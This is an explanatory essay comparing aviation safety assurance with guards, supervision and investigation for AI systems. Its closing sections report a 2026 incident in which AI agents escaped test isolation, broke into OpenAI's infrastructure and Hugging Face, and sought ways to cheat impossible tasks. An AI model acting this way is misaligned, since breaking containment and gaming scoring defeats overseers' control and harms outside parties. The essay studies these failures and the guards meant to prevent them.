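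Damour and colleagues divided part of the range of possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored the answers for any box where the proof failed. To keep the work manageable, they considered only one speed for each aircraft and only encounters at the moment of closest approach.

Christensen and colleagues covered more situations but checked individual points instead of whole boxes. They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that advise pilots to turn, or to climb or descend. They trained the networks on every entry in the tables and tested them on the same entries. Developers normally avoid testing on training data because a network can memorise its examples without learning to handle new ones. Here the aim was to memorise the tables, and the training data already included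 every entry.

| | HCAS (turning) | VCAS (climbing or descending) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored answers | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

One MiB is about a million bytes. On an ordinary desktop processor, both systems took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce an advisory, and ACAS X needs only one advisory per second.

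Christensen and colleagues compare the totals, 4.8 and 222.8 MiB, with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. The safety nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller, but they are for simplified systems, while ACAS X is a full one. A plain list of the correct advisory at every point, using one byte for each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format could cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, though engineers could compress a plain list too. The experiment therefore demonstrates a way to guarantee the right advisory at every point, but not yet a saving in memory.

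The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If a network got the same 0.35 per cent of its points wrong, the system would have to store about four million answers for it. In the present format, these would take almost 900 megabytes, more than the flight computer's entire memory. A compact format would take less than a tenth of that space, but a full system needs many networks, and the more complicated table may be harder to learn.

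The guarantee also applies only to the points on the grid. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, or about one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. Real encounters fall between these values, and the system rounds each to the nearest point, so it would give the same advice for an intruder four degrees to one side as for one straight ahead. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points instead, so the safety net's advice can differ from theirs between points. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the full system has to handle speeds up to 600 knots, about five times faster.

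The method relies on checking every possible input in advance. That can be done for 36 million points, but not for camera images, because there are too many possible images to check.

### What regulators plan to require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting certification to systems that learn from data. It first developed its approach, called learning assurance, in a joint report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds neural networks for aircraft. In a later paper, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was guaranteeing that a system trained on samples would perform well enough on data it had never seen.

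Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA's version for machine learning is a W, with extra steps in the middle. Developers collect and check the data, plan and carry out the training, and verify the trained model. They then convert the model into software that can run on the aircraft and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

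One of EASA's objectives asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a model might perform on new data than on its training data. EASA's guidance acknowledges that the available mathematical limits are usually too loose to help with large networks. A simple one for a model chosen from M possibilities, using n independent examples, is

gap ≤ √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n],

which holds with probability 1 − δ. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. Keeping the gap below one percentage point would take about 110 billion examples. Researchers have found tighter limits, but even a gap of one percentage point would be far too large for a function that may fail only once in 100,000 hours. A safety net avoids the problem because engineers have checked every point on the grid.

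These rules are not yet in force. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it would follow in 2026. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds systems that can operate with little or no human intervention and systems that learn by trial and error. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

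EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are writing a more detailed standard, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. Their joint committee began work in 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies expected to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion report on systems that learn by trial and error is due in mid-2027.

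The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between systems that stop learning before they enter service and systems that continue to learn in use. It recommends introducing AI step by step, beginning with less critical uses.

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the avionics maker Avidyne, may become the first learned system approved for a safety-related job in the cockpit. It uses cameras and neural networks to spot other aircraft, birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilots. According to AIN (2025), the companies are seeking approval at Level C. That level is easier to justify because PilotEye adds to existing traffic-avoidance systems rather than replacing them. AOPA, the American pilots' association, reported in October 2025 that the FAA and EASA were still assessing PilotEye, and neither seems to have announced an approval since.

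Engineers can also use a learned system as a development tool that is never installed in the aircraft. EASA (2026) suggests that such a tool may not need its own approval if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. A language model could then write flight software, provided engineers checked its code against DO-178C as they would a colleague's.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending mathematical proof to much more capable systems by combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof might guarantee that harm is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. In collision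 avoidance, the world model would be the model of how two aircraft move, and the specification could be a limit on the chance of a near collision.

The proof can be about something the AI produces rather than the AI's own parameters. For example, an AI could design a conventional controller for a power grid and write a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within limits. Operators would run the controller only if a simple program had confirmed that the proof was valid. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director.

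AI has become much better at writing proofs since then. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested language models on thousands of programming tasks in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). For each task, a model received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27 per cent in Lean. Newer models probably do better. If AI can write proofs with little human effort, engineers could verify far more software than they could when verifying a kernel took 20 person-years.

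But better proof-writing does not make the world model accurate. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof concerns the symbols in a model, and that nobody can model a human body or a society accurately enough for the proof to guarantee what happens in reality. A verifier that used Boeing's mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS might have produced a valid proof that MCAS was safe.

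Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee depends on the world model, but they argue that the model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that might. If Boeing's model had allowed for pilots taking anywhere from two seconds to a minute to react, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem. But a model that allows for too much makes every useful action look unsafe. Engineers also can't allow for a possibility they haven't thought of. De Havilland, for example, did not realise that its strength test had made the Comet cabin it tested more resistant to fatigue.

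Proof is most useful where engineers can test the world model thoroughly. They can check a model of two aircraft against recordings of real flights and the laws of motion, and add a guard that takes over if the aircraft leave the conditions the model covers. A proof about an AI agent that answers a company's emails would need a model of how each recipient might react, including by misunderstanding a message or forwarding it, but engineers have no such model.

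## Can a simpler, trusted system guard a learned one?

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple checkers, or guards, for learned systems. A guard has to check only the system's current situation, while a proof has to cover every situation the system might encounter.

Suppose a neural network flies a small drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, called a geofence. The network is the primary controller, and it proposes a new command several times a second. Before the drone obeys, the guard predicts where the command would take it and how fast it would then be moving. If the drone could still stop inside the fence from there, the guard passes the command on unchanged. If not, the guard blocks the command and a simple backup controller brakes the drone to a hover. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in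 this form:

command = the primary's command, if it leads to a state in the safe set;
command = the backup's command, otherwise.

The safe set contains every combination of position and speed from which the backup can keep the drone inside the fence. A drone that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because either the network's command keeps it there or the backup does. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the guard again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the design's advantages, but warns that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

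The guard in this example needs no learned parts. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. But the guard enforces only the fence, so the drone could still hit a bird inside it. If the network and the guard share a satellite receiver, a false position could also make both fail. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) include avoiding such common-cause failures among their design principles for self-driving cars.

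### Where the design comes from

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast but untrusted program might sort a list. A checker then checks whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result fails, or the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says the main lesson is that a system needs a simple, reliable core, and that this matters more than how different its parts are.

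A guard simple enough to verify also avoids the shared failures that weaken N-version programming. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command on one flight in 10,000, and engineers are 99 per cent confident that the guard has no faults. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time, the chance of an accident on a flight is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Engineers don't have to assume that the network and the guard fail on different inputs, because a fault-free guard never fails. The 99 per cent confidence has to cover the guard's requirements and sensors as well as its code.

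Aviation already has a standard for such guards, ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to keep a drone's flight within safe bounds when some of its functions are too complex to verify in the usual way. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider such guards the most likely way to certify neural-network controllers in the near term.

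The guard then has to meet the strictest requirements. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement in which engineers develop the monitor to Level A of DO-178C and the complex function only to Level C. A learned function would still have to reach Level C, and Fenn and colleagues knew of no widely accepted way to show that it had. They also warn that simple checks, such as whether an output is within a normal range, may not be enough. Adding more checks makes the monitor more complex and so harder to verify.

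### When the backup has to take over

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show why a guard can't wait until the system reaches its limit. If a drone flies towards the fence at speed v, brakes at a rate b, and takes a time τ to start braking, it needs a distance of

vτ + v²/2b.

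With a half-second delay and braking of 3 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 15 metres per second needs 45 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second it needs 165 metres. Engineers also have to allow for errors in the measured position, for the network accelerating the drone during the delay, and for a tailwind that weakens the braking. If they allow too little, the drone crosses the fence, and if they allow too much, a large part of its airspace becomes unusable.

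The backup must also leave the vehicle in a state where it can stay safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path for an aeroplane that can't hover and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A car can stop, but Törngren and colleagues point out that stopping in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway can be dangerous. A self-driving car's backup may therefore have to steer to the side of the road, which makes the backup more complicated.

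Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may head straight for the limit again, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as being on a clear path.

### Pulling F-16s out of dives

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

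The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and takes over when that path would pass too close to the ground. On the F-16 it always uses this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognise from their training.

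The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and so lose its protection. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which its manoeuvre could still clear the ground. By then, a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors can follow the opposite policy, because reopening unnecessarily is a small nuisance compared with closing on someone.

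A faulty guard can itself cause an accident. If the navigation sensors gave the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the equipment it relies on and does not intervene if that equipment has failed.

Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. It has been on the F-35 since 2019, and the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Ground collisions account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. The 98 per cent figure is the developer's own, but the individual rescues are strong evidence that the design works.

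Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the primary controller it guards is a human pilot. Like a neural network, a pilot's brain can't be verified, so the system's success is encouraging for guarding neural networks. But the ground stays still and is already mapped, which makes preventing a crash into it much easier than preventing collisions on a city street.

### A guard has to see the pedestrian

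A simple program can check whether a self-driving car's planned path would hit anything on the car's internal map of its surroundings. But the car builds that map with a learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the program can approve a path that would hit them.

On 18 March 2018 in Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing the official investigation, report that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing how it classified her.

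| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

As a result, the car's software never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby call its method of combining sensor data particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

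A guard can sometimes protect a car without knowing what the objects around it are. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a safety system that treats every object alike and keeps the car outside a box drawn around each one. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres a second, so an object 5.6 seconds ahead is 100 metres away. Hard braking can stop the car in about 23 metres.

The guard still has to predict where the object will go. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second enters an ordinary traffic lane about 1.3 seconds before reaching the middle of it. A car due to reach that point at the same time is only 23 metres away when the person steps into the lane, which leaves no time for any delay in braking. To brake sooner, the guard would have to react to people outside the lane, many of whom will never step into it. A guard without learned perception therefore tends to act either too late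 or too often.

Emergency braking also addresses only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which the braking systems in ordinary cars did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

Nuclear power stations use layers of protection to reduce the need for crude interventions. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back if it approaches a limit, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system that concentrates on safety. If the primary system wrongly judged that it could drive over a cardboard box, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment, but the middle layer could change lanes well before that. If the car needs an intervention once in 1,000 hours and the middle layer handles 99 per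 cent of cases, emergency braking happens only once in 100,000 hours.

If the middle layer shares a map with the primary system, it can't react to a pedestrian missing from that map, so it needs its own perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design in this direction by having learned and safety components cooperate in perceiving the surroundings. But two perception systems may still miss the same unusual object, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider differences between such systems a weak basis for assurance.

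### How much credit should the model get?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how to make a system with learned parts safe. In the pure form of the dependability view, engineers assume that the model may do anything, and rely on guards and backups for safety. In the trustworthiness view, engineers seek assurance of the model itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions, and in the pure form they rely fully on that assurance.

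The case for the dependability view depends on how opaque learned systems are. The geofenced drone is a strong example in its favor, because the drone's guard works even if the network is terrible. On a street, however, the guard may itself need learned perception, and engineers then need some confidence in that perception. A better model also triggers the backup less often, which matters when the backup can only brake hard.

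For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby think both views are needed. They would let the first guards use some learned perception, put simpler guards behind them, and end with a conventional guard that engineers can fully verify. The plan is convincing for hazards the last guard can detect. For any other hazard, the safety claim is only as strong as the evidence about the learned parts.

### What a guard can check for an AI agent

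An AI agent acts through software tools, so a guard can check each action before a tool carries it out. If an agent buys office supplies, the payment software can refuse any order above £200 and stop all orders once they reach £1,000 in a week. The weekly limit is necessary because twenty orders of £199 would each pass the first check. Like the geofence, these limits need no learned parts, because the guard only has to compare numbers.

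Narrow permissions remove some hazards altogether. If an agent answers questions about deliveries, a company can give it an account that can read delivery records but can't change them or open the payroll. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system never needs to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so it should be unable to do so.

Like the drone's guard, which has to act while there is still room to brake, an agent's guard has to act before any step that nobody can undo. Software can make some steps reversible by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding a payment overnight, but it can't make someone forget a confidential email. Stopping the agent is usually safe, but if it stops halfway through moving customer records, some may be missing from both databases. Transactions like Tandem's can solve this by undoing the unfinished move.

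Actions that are harmless separately can still cause harm together. An agent may need to read salary records for one task and email a supplier for another, but it should not send the supplier the salaries. To prevent this, a guard has to track where information came from. The limits also have to work, and the containment failures of 2026, covered in the next section, show that they sometimes don't.

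Some answers can be checked too. Besides testing code and checking proofs, a guard can repeat a loan decision with the applicant's race or gender changed, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. If the decision changes, something is wrong, but an unchanged decision may still be bad, or the model may be inferring race from the applicant's address.

Checking whether a statement is true is much harder. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, can add phrases that nobody said, which may put the wrong drugs in a medical record. A guard could confirm that each drug exists and that the dose is normal. To check that the doctor prescribed the drug, the guard would have to interpret the recording, which takes another learned system. Advice is harder still to check, because the same dose may help one patient and harm another, so the guard would also need information about the patient. Developers can make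 a model answer from a set of approved documents, but it may retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one.

Restrictions trained into the model can reduce such errors, but they rely on the same interpretation of the situation as its answers. If that interpretation is wrong, both may fail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also want guards outside the model, and they fear that companies will remove these guards as models improve.

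### A person as the guard

When software can't make a judgment, companies often ask a person to make it. Aviation has long done this too. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety assurance at the time relied on automation handing control to a human. Hobbs and Li recommend that a person approve every action when there is plenty of time between decisions, and watch and intervene if needed when the system acts too fast for that.

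A human guard has to notice the problem, choose the right response and be able to carry it out in time. In the F-16 incident, the student's instructor saw the dive from another aircraft. He radioed an order to recover as the student passed 12,500 feet, and repeated it at 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the dive's average speed, about four seconds separated the first call from the third. But the student was unconscious, and the instructor could not fly the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call.

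People can also respond wrongly even when they have good information. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. On earlier 737s the cabin air had come from the right engine, so the pilots concluded that the right engine was faulty and shut it down. Several instruments correctly pointed to the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first explanation. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth.

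Human supervisors also have trouble staying attentive when the automation usually works. Bloomfield and Rushby report that supervisors tend either to ignore a system or to trust it completely, which researchers call automation bias. According to Hobbs and Li, people generally assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust once it makes a mistake. Investigators found that the Uber car's safety driver had been distracted by her phone.

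If a supervisor takes two seconds to start braking, a car going 40 miles per hour travels 36 metres in that time and another 23 while braking, or 59 in all. A supervisor who noticed a pedestrian 100 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact, could stop comfortably, but one who looked up three seconds before impact would have only 54 metres and would hit the pedestrian.

A person approving an AI agent's actions in an office has more time, but may see very few problems. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, its supervisor sees one harmful request among the 1,000 in a five-day week. Few people would read all of them carefully. If software automatically allows small, reversible actions and refers only five requests a day to the supervisor, that leaves 25 a week, which a person can examine carefully. This helps only if the software refers the harmful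 request instead of allowing it.

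## What did accident investigation and independent certification add, and does AI have them?

Guards and human supervisors deal mainly with hazards that somebody has already thought of. The aviation industry finds many other hazards by studying what goes wrong in service. Pilots and mechanics report problems, and investigators independent of the manufacturer and the regulator look for the cause and publish what they find. A regulator can then order airlines to fix every aircraft that might have the same problem.

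In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Since 1976 the US has had a confidential scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, for passing on such warnings. Pilots may not want to confess a mistake to the FAA, which can punish them, so NASA receives the reports instead and removes the names. The FAA also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

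The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents. It has the legal power to demand evidence, and it doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), without criticising itself. The companies that built and flew the aircraft supply experts, but the NTSB decides what the evidence shows. It can only recommend changes. The FAA issues binding orders, called airworthiness directives, and an airline that ignores one can't legally fly the aircraft.

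### From one dive to 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising in clear, smooth air. The autopilot levelled the aircraft within about five seconds, after it had lost only about 100 feet. But people and a service cart had hit the ceiling, and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial website.

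New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) describes how investigators narrowed down the cause. The flight recorder showed that the elevators had moved to push the nose down, which ruled out turbulence. The autopilot had been flying, which ruled out the pilots, and the sensors had no defects. That left the two elevator and aileron computers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue had already traced the dive to one of them and replaced it. Thales, which makes the computers, examined them in France while NTSB investigators watched.

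Airbus concluded that radiation had probably flipped a bit in the computer, and that a recent software update had left it less able to catch such an error. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that error-correcting memory doesn't protect values inside the processor, so aircraft rely mainly on redundant computers. On Flight 1230 the other computer took over, but only after the dive had begun. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, though he says he can only guess. Software he worked on for the A380's landing gear kept three copies of every critical value so it could restore a corrupted one from the others.

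On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders. Airlines had to remove the update before an affected aircraft next carried passengers, normally by reinstalling the previous version. The orders covered about 6,000 aircraft worldwide. The software change took a few hours at most, though some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 aircraft on the US register needed the fix, at three hours' labour and $255 each, not counting parts. The FAA normally invites public comment before making a rule, but here it invited comments afterwards. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, according to SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre.

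One dive with no serious injuries was enough to ground aircraft because regulators feared that a stronger movement of the elevators could break an aircraft. The FAA allows each catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours, and 6,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 46 years to fly that long. Even if all of them had flown with the update for a full year, one dive in that time would suggest a rate of roughly one per 22 million hours. The aircraft would then have met the limit only if fewer than one such dive in 46 was catastrophic, and nobody could show that the proportion was that low.

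The regulators acted before anyone had established the cause. Airbus's alert mentioned solar flares, while New York magazine describes a particle from a distant exploding star. The NTSB had still not published its final report in August 2026. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The proposal clarifies which computers the order covers and allows airlines to install other safe versions. EASA (2026) has since issued the revised order, and attributes the weakness to the software update.

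Acting on a suspected cause was sensible because the fix took little work and returned the aircraft to software with a good record. The modifications to the Comet after its first crash also addressed suspected causes, but they were new and did not fix the actual cause.

### Reports that nobody acted on

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA had already collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and airliners in recent years, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Controllers had also repeatedly warned that a helicopter route passed too close to the approach to one runway. The route left at most 75 feet between aircraft.

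CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA and addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the agency. Officials had changed the helicopter routes within weeks of the crash, but AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported in November 2026 that safety gaps remained, including a conflict over altitude requirements for the routes. A reporting scheme can collect the right warnings and still fail to prevent an accident, but independent investigators can at least expose the failure, even when the regulator is responsible for it.

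### When the manufacturer certifies itself

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The inquiries into the 737 MAX found serious problems with this arrangement. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that at least four of the FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing knew of this result. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

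An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had therefore given up judgments that it should have kept, and didn't receive the information it needed to recognize this. These failures added to the problem that Boeing paid the people who checked its work. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020.

The FAA can still withhold approval when it learns of a problem. In autumn 2026 it delayed certifying the 737 MAX 10 because a software fault could force the autopilot into a simpler mode during an aborted landing. An FAA review board then decided the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots kept full control and the cockpit indications were clear, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing 737 Max Glitch Found Not to Be Safety Issue by FAA* (2026). In August, the FAA had already approved the smaller MAX 7, which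 has the same software.

### Do airliners owe their safety to experience?

John Downer, a researcher on technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that calculations and tests cannot explain why airliners are so safe. Before a new type of airliner enters service, engineers have to show that certain failures will be extraordinarily rare. They can't test for billions of hours, so they rely on calculations and on shorter tests that stand in for real flight. Every such test differs from real flight in countless ways, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. When they test an engine against birds, for example, they have to choose the number, weight and speed of the birds.

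Downer uses the term "rational accidents" for accidents caused by a belief that engineers had good grounds to hold but that turned out to be wrong. The Comet accidents are an example, since de Havilland had no reason to think that its strength test would make the cabin last longer in the fatigue test.

Airliners are nevertheless very safe. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and airlines flying them a great deal. A new airliner is so similar to earlier ones that most lessons from decades of accidents still apply to it. By the time engineers calculate that a part will almost never fail, similar parts have often flown for many millions of hours. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are few and varied, so their operators have much less experience to learn from.

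The A320 order supports Downer's argument, because airlines restored safety by returning to a version with more service experience. One contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, was astonished that the developers had got the system right and then got it wrong in a later version. This is less surprising if, as Downer argues, any change to a design makes some of the earlier experience less relevant.

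But experience with a design can't protect its first passengers. The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, yet no passenger died in a 777 crash until 2013, 18 years after it entered service. If safety came almost entirely from experience with a design, an aircraft with such different controls should have had a worse start. One aircraft type can't settle the question, though, and Downer could reply that most of the 777 was familiar and that Boeing could learn from Airbus's years of flying with electronic controls.

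A stronger argument for formal assurance is that engineers need it to interpret experience. As the earlier section on testing explains, a clean record supports much stronger predictions when there are already good reasons to trust the design. Someone also has to decide whether a new design is similar enough to an old one for the old record to count. The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft with decades of service, but that service provided no evidence about MCAS. A proper check of Boeing's assumptions about pilots could have revealed this gap before anyone died. Downer gives good reasons not to take a calculated 10⁻⁹ literally, but engineers still need the analysis behind it.

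### A few months between models

Airlines have flown the A320 since 1988, and the JetBlue aircraft was 20 years old. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later. The NTSB took longer than that to publish even a preliminary report on the JetBlue dive. At that pace, investigators of an accident involving Opus 4.5 would have published nothing before Opus 4.6 was in use.

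Heavy use makes up for some of this, because it quickly reveals common faults that users notice. But ten weeks is too short to reveal harm that takes months to appear, such as damage from a hidden flaw in software the model wrote. And since retraining can affect the whole model, nobody knows how much of the experience with one version applies to the next.

AI companies have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw a faulty version from every customer within hours, without sending a mechanic to each one. This doesn't work for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't remove the copies. The company also needs an older version without the fault to switch customers back to. If Downer is right, a hospital that depends on a model should want to keep one well-understood version for years, even when a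 newer one scores better on tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but both forms of isolation failed. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents compromised part of its own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

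About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test scored their work. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

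As with the Washington collision, there had been warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had exploited security flaws and escaped from test environments in the preceding weeks, and that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first emerged in May. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers didn't intend, as a failure of security.

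### Who investigated, and on whose terms?

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and began a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published a joint one.

| | US air-accident investigation | METR and Redwood | OpenAI's review |
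|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | NTSB | OpenAI, by invitation | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | NTSB | OpenAI and the investigators together | OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | NTSB can compel it | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | OpenAI's own records |
| Who controls the published text | NTSB | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | OpenAI |
| Who can order a fix | FAA | Nobody | OpenAI, for its own systems |

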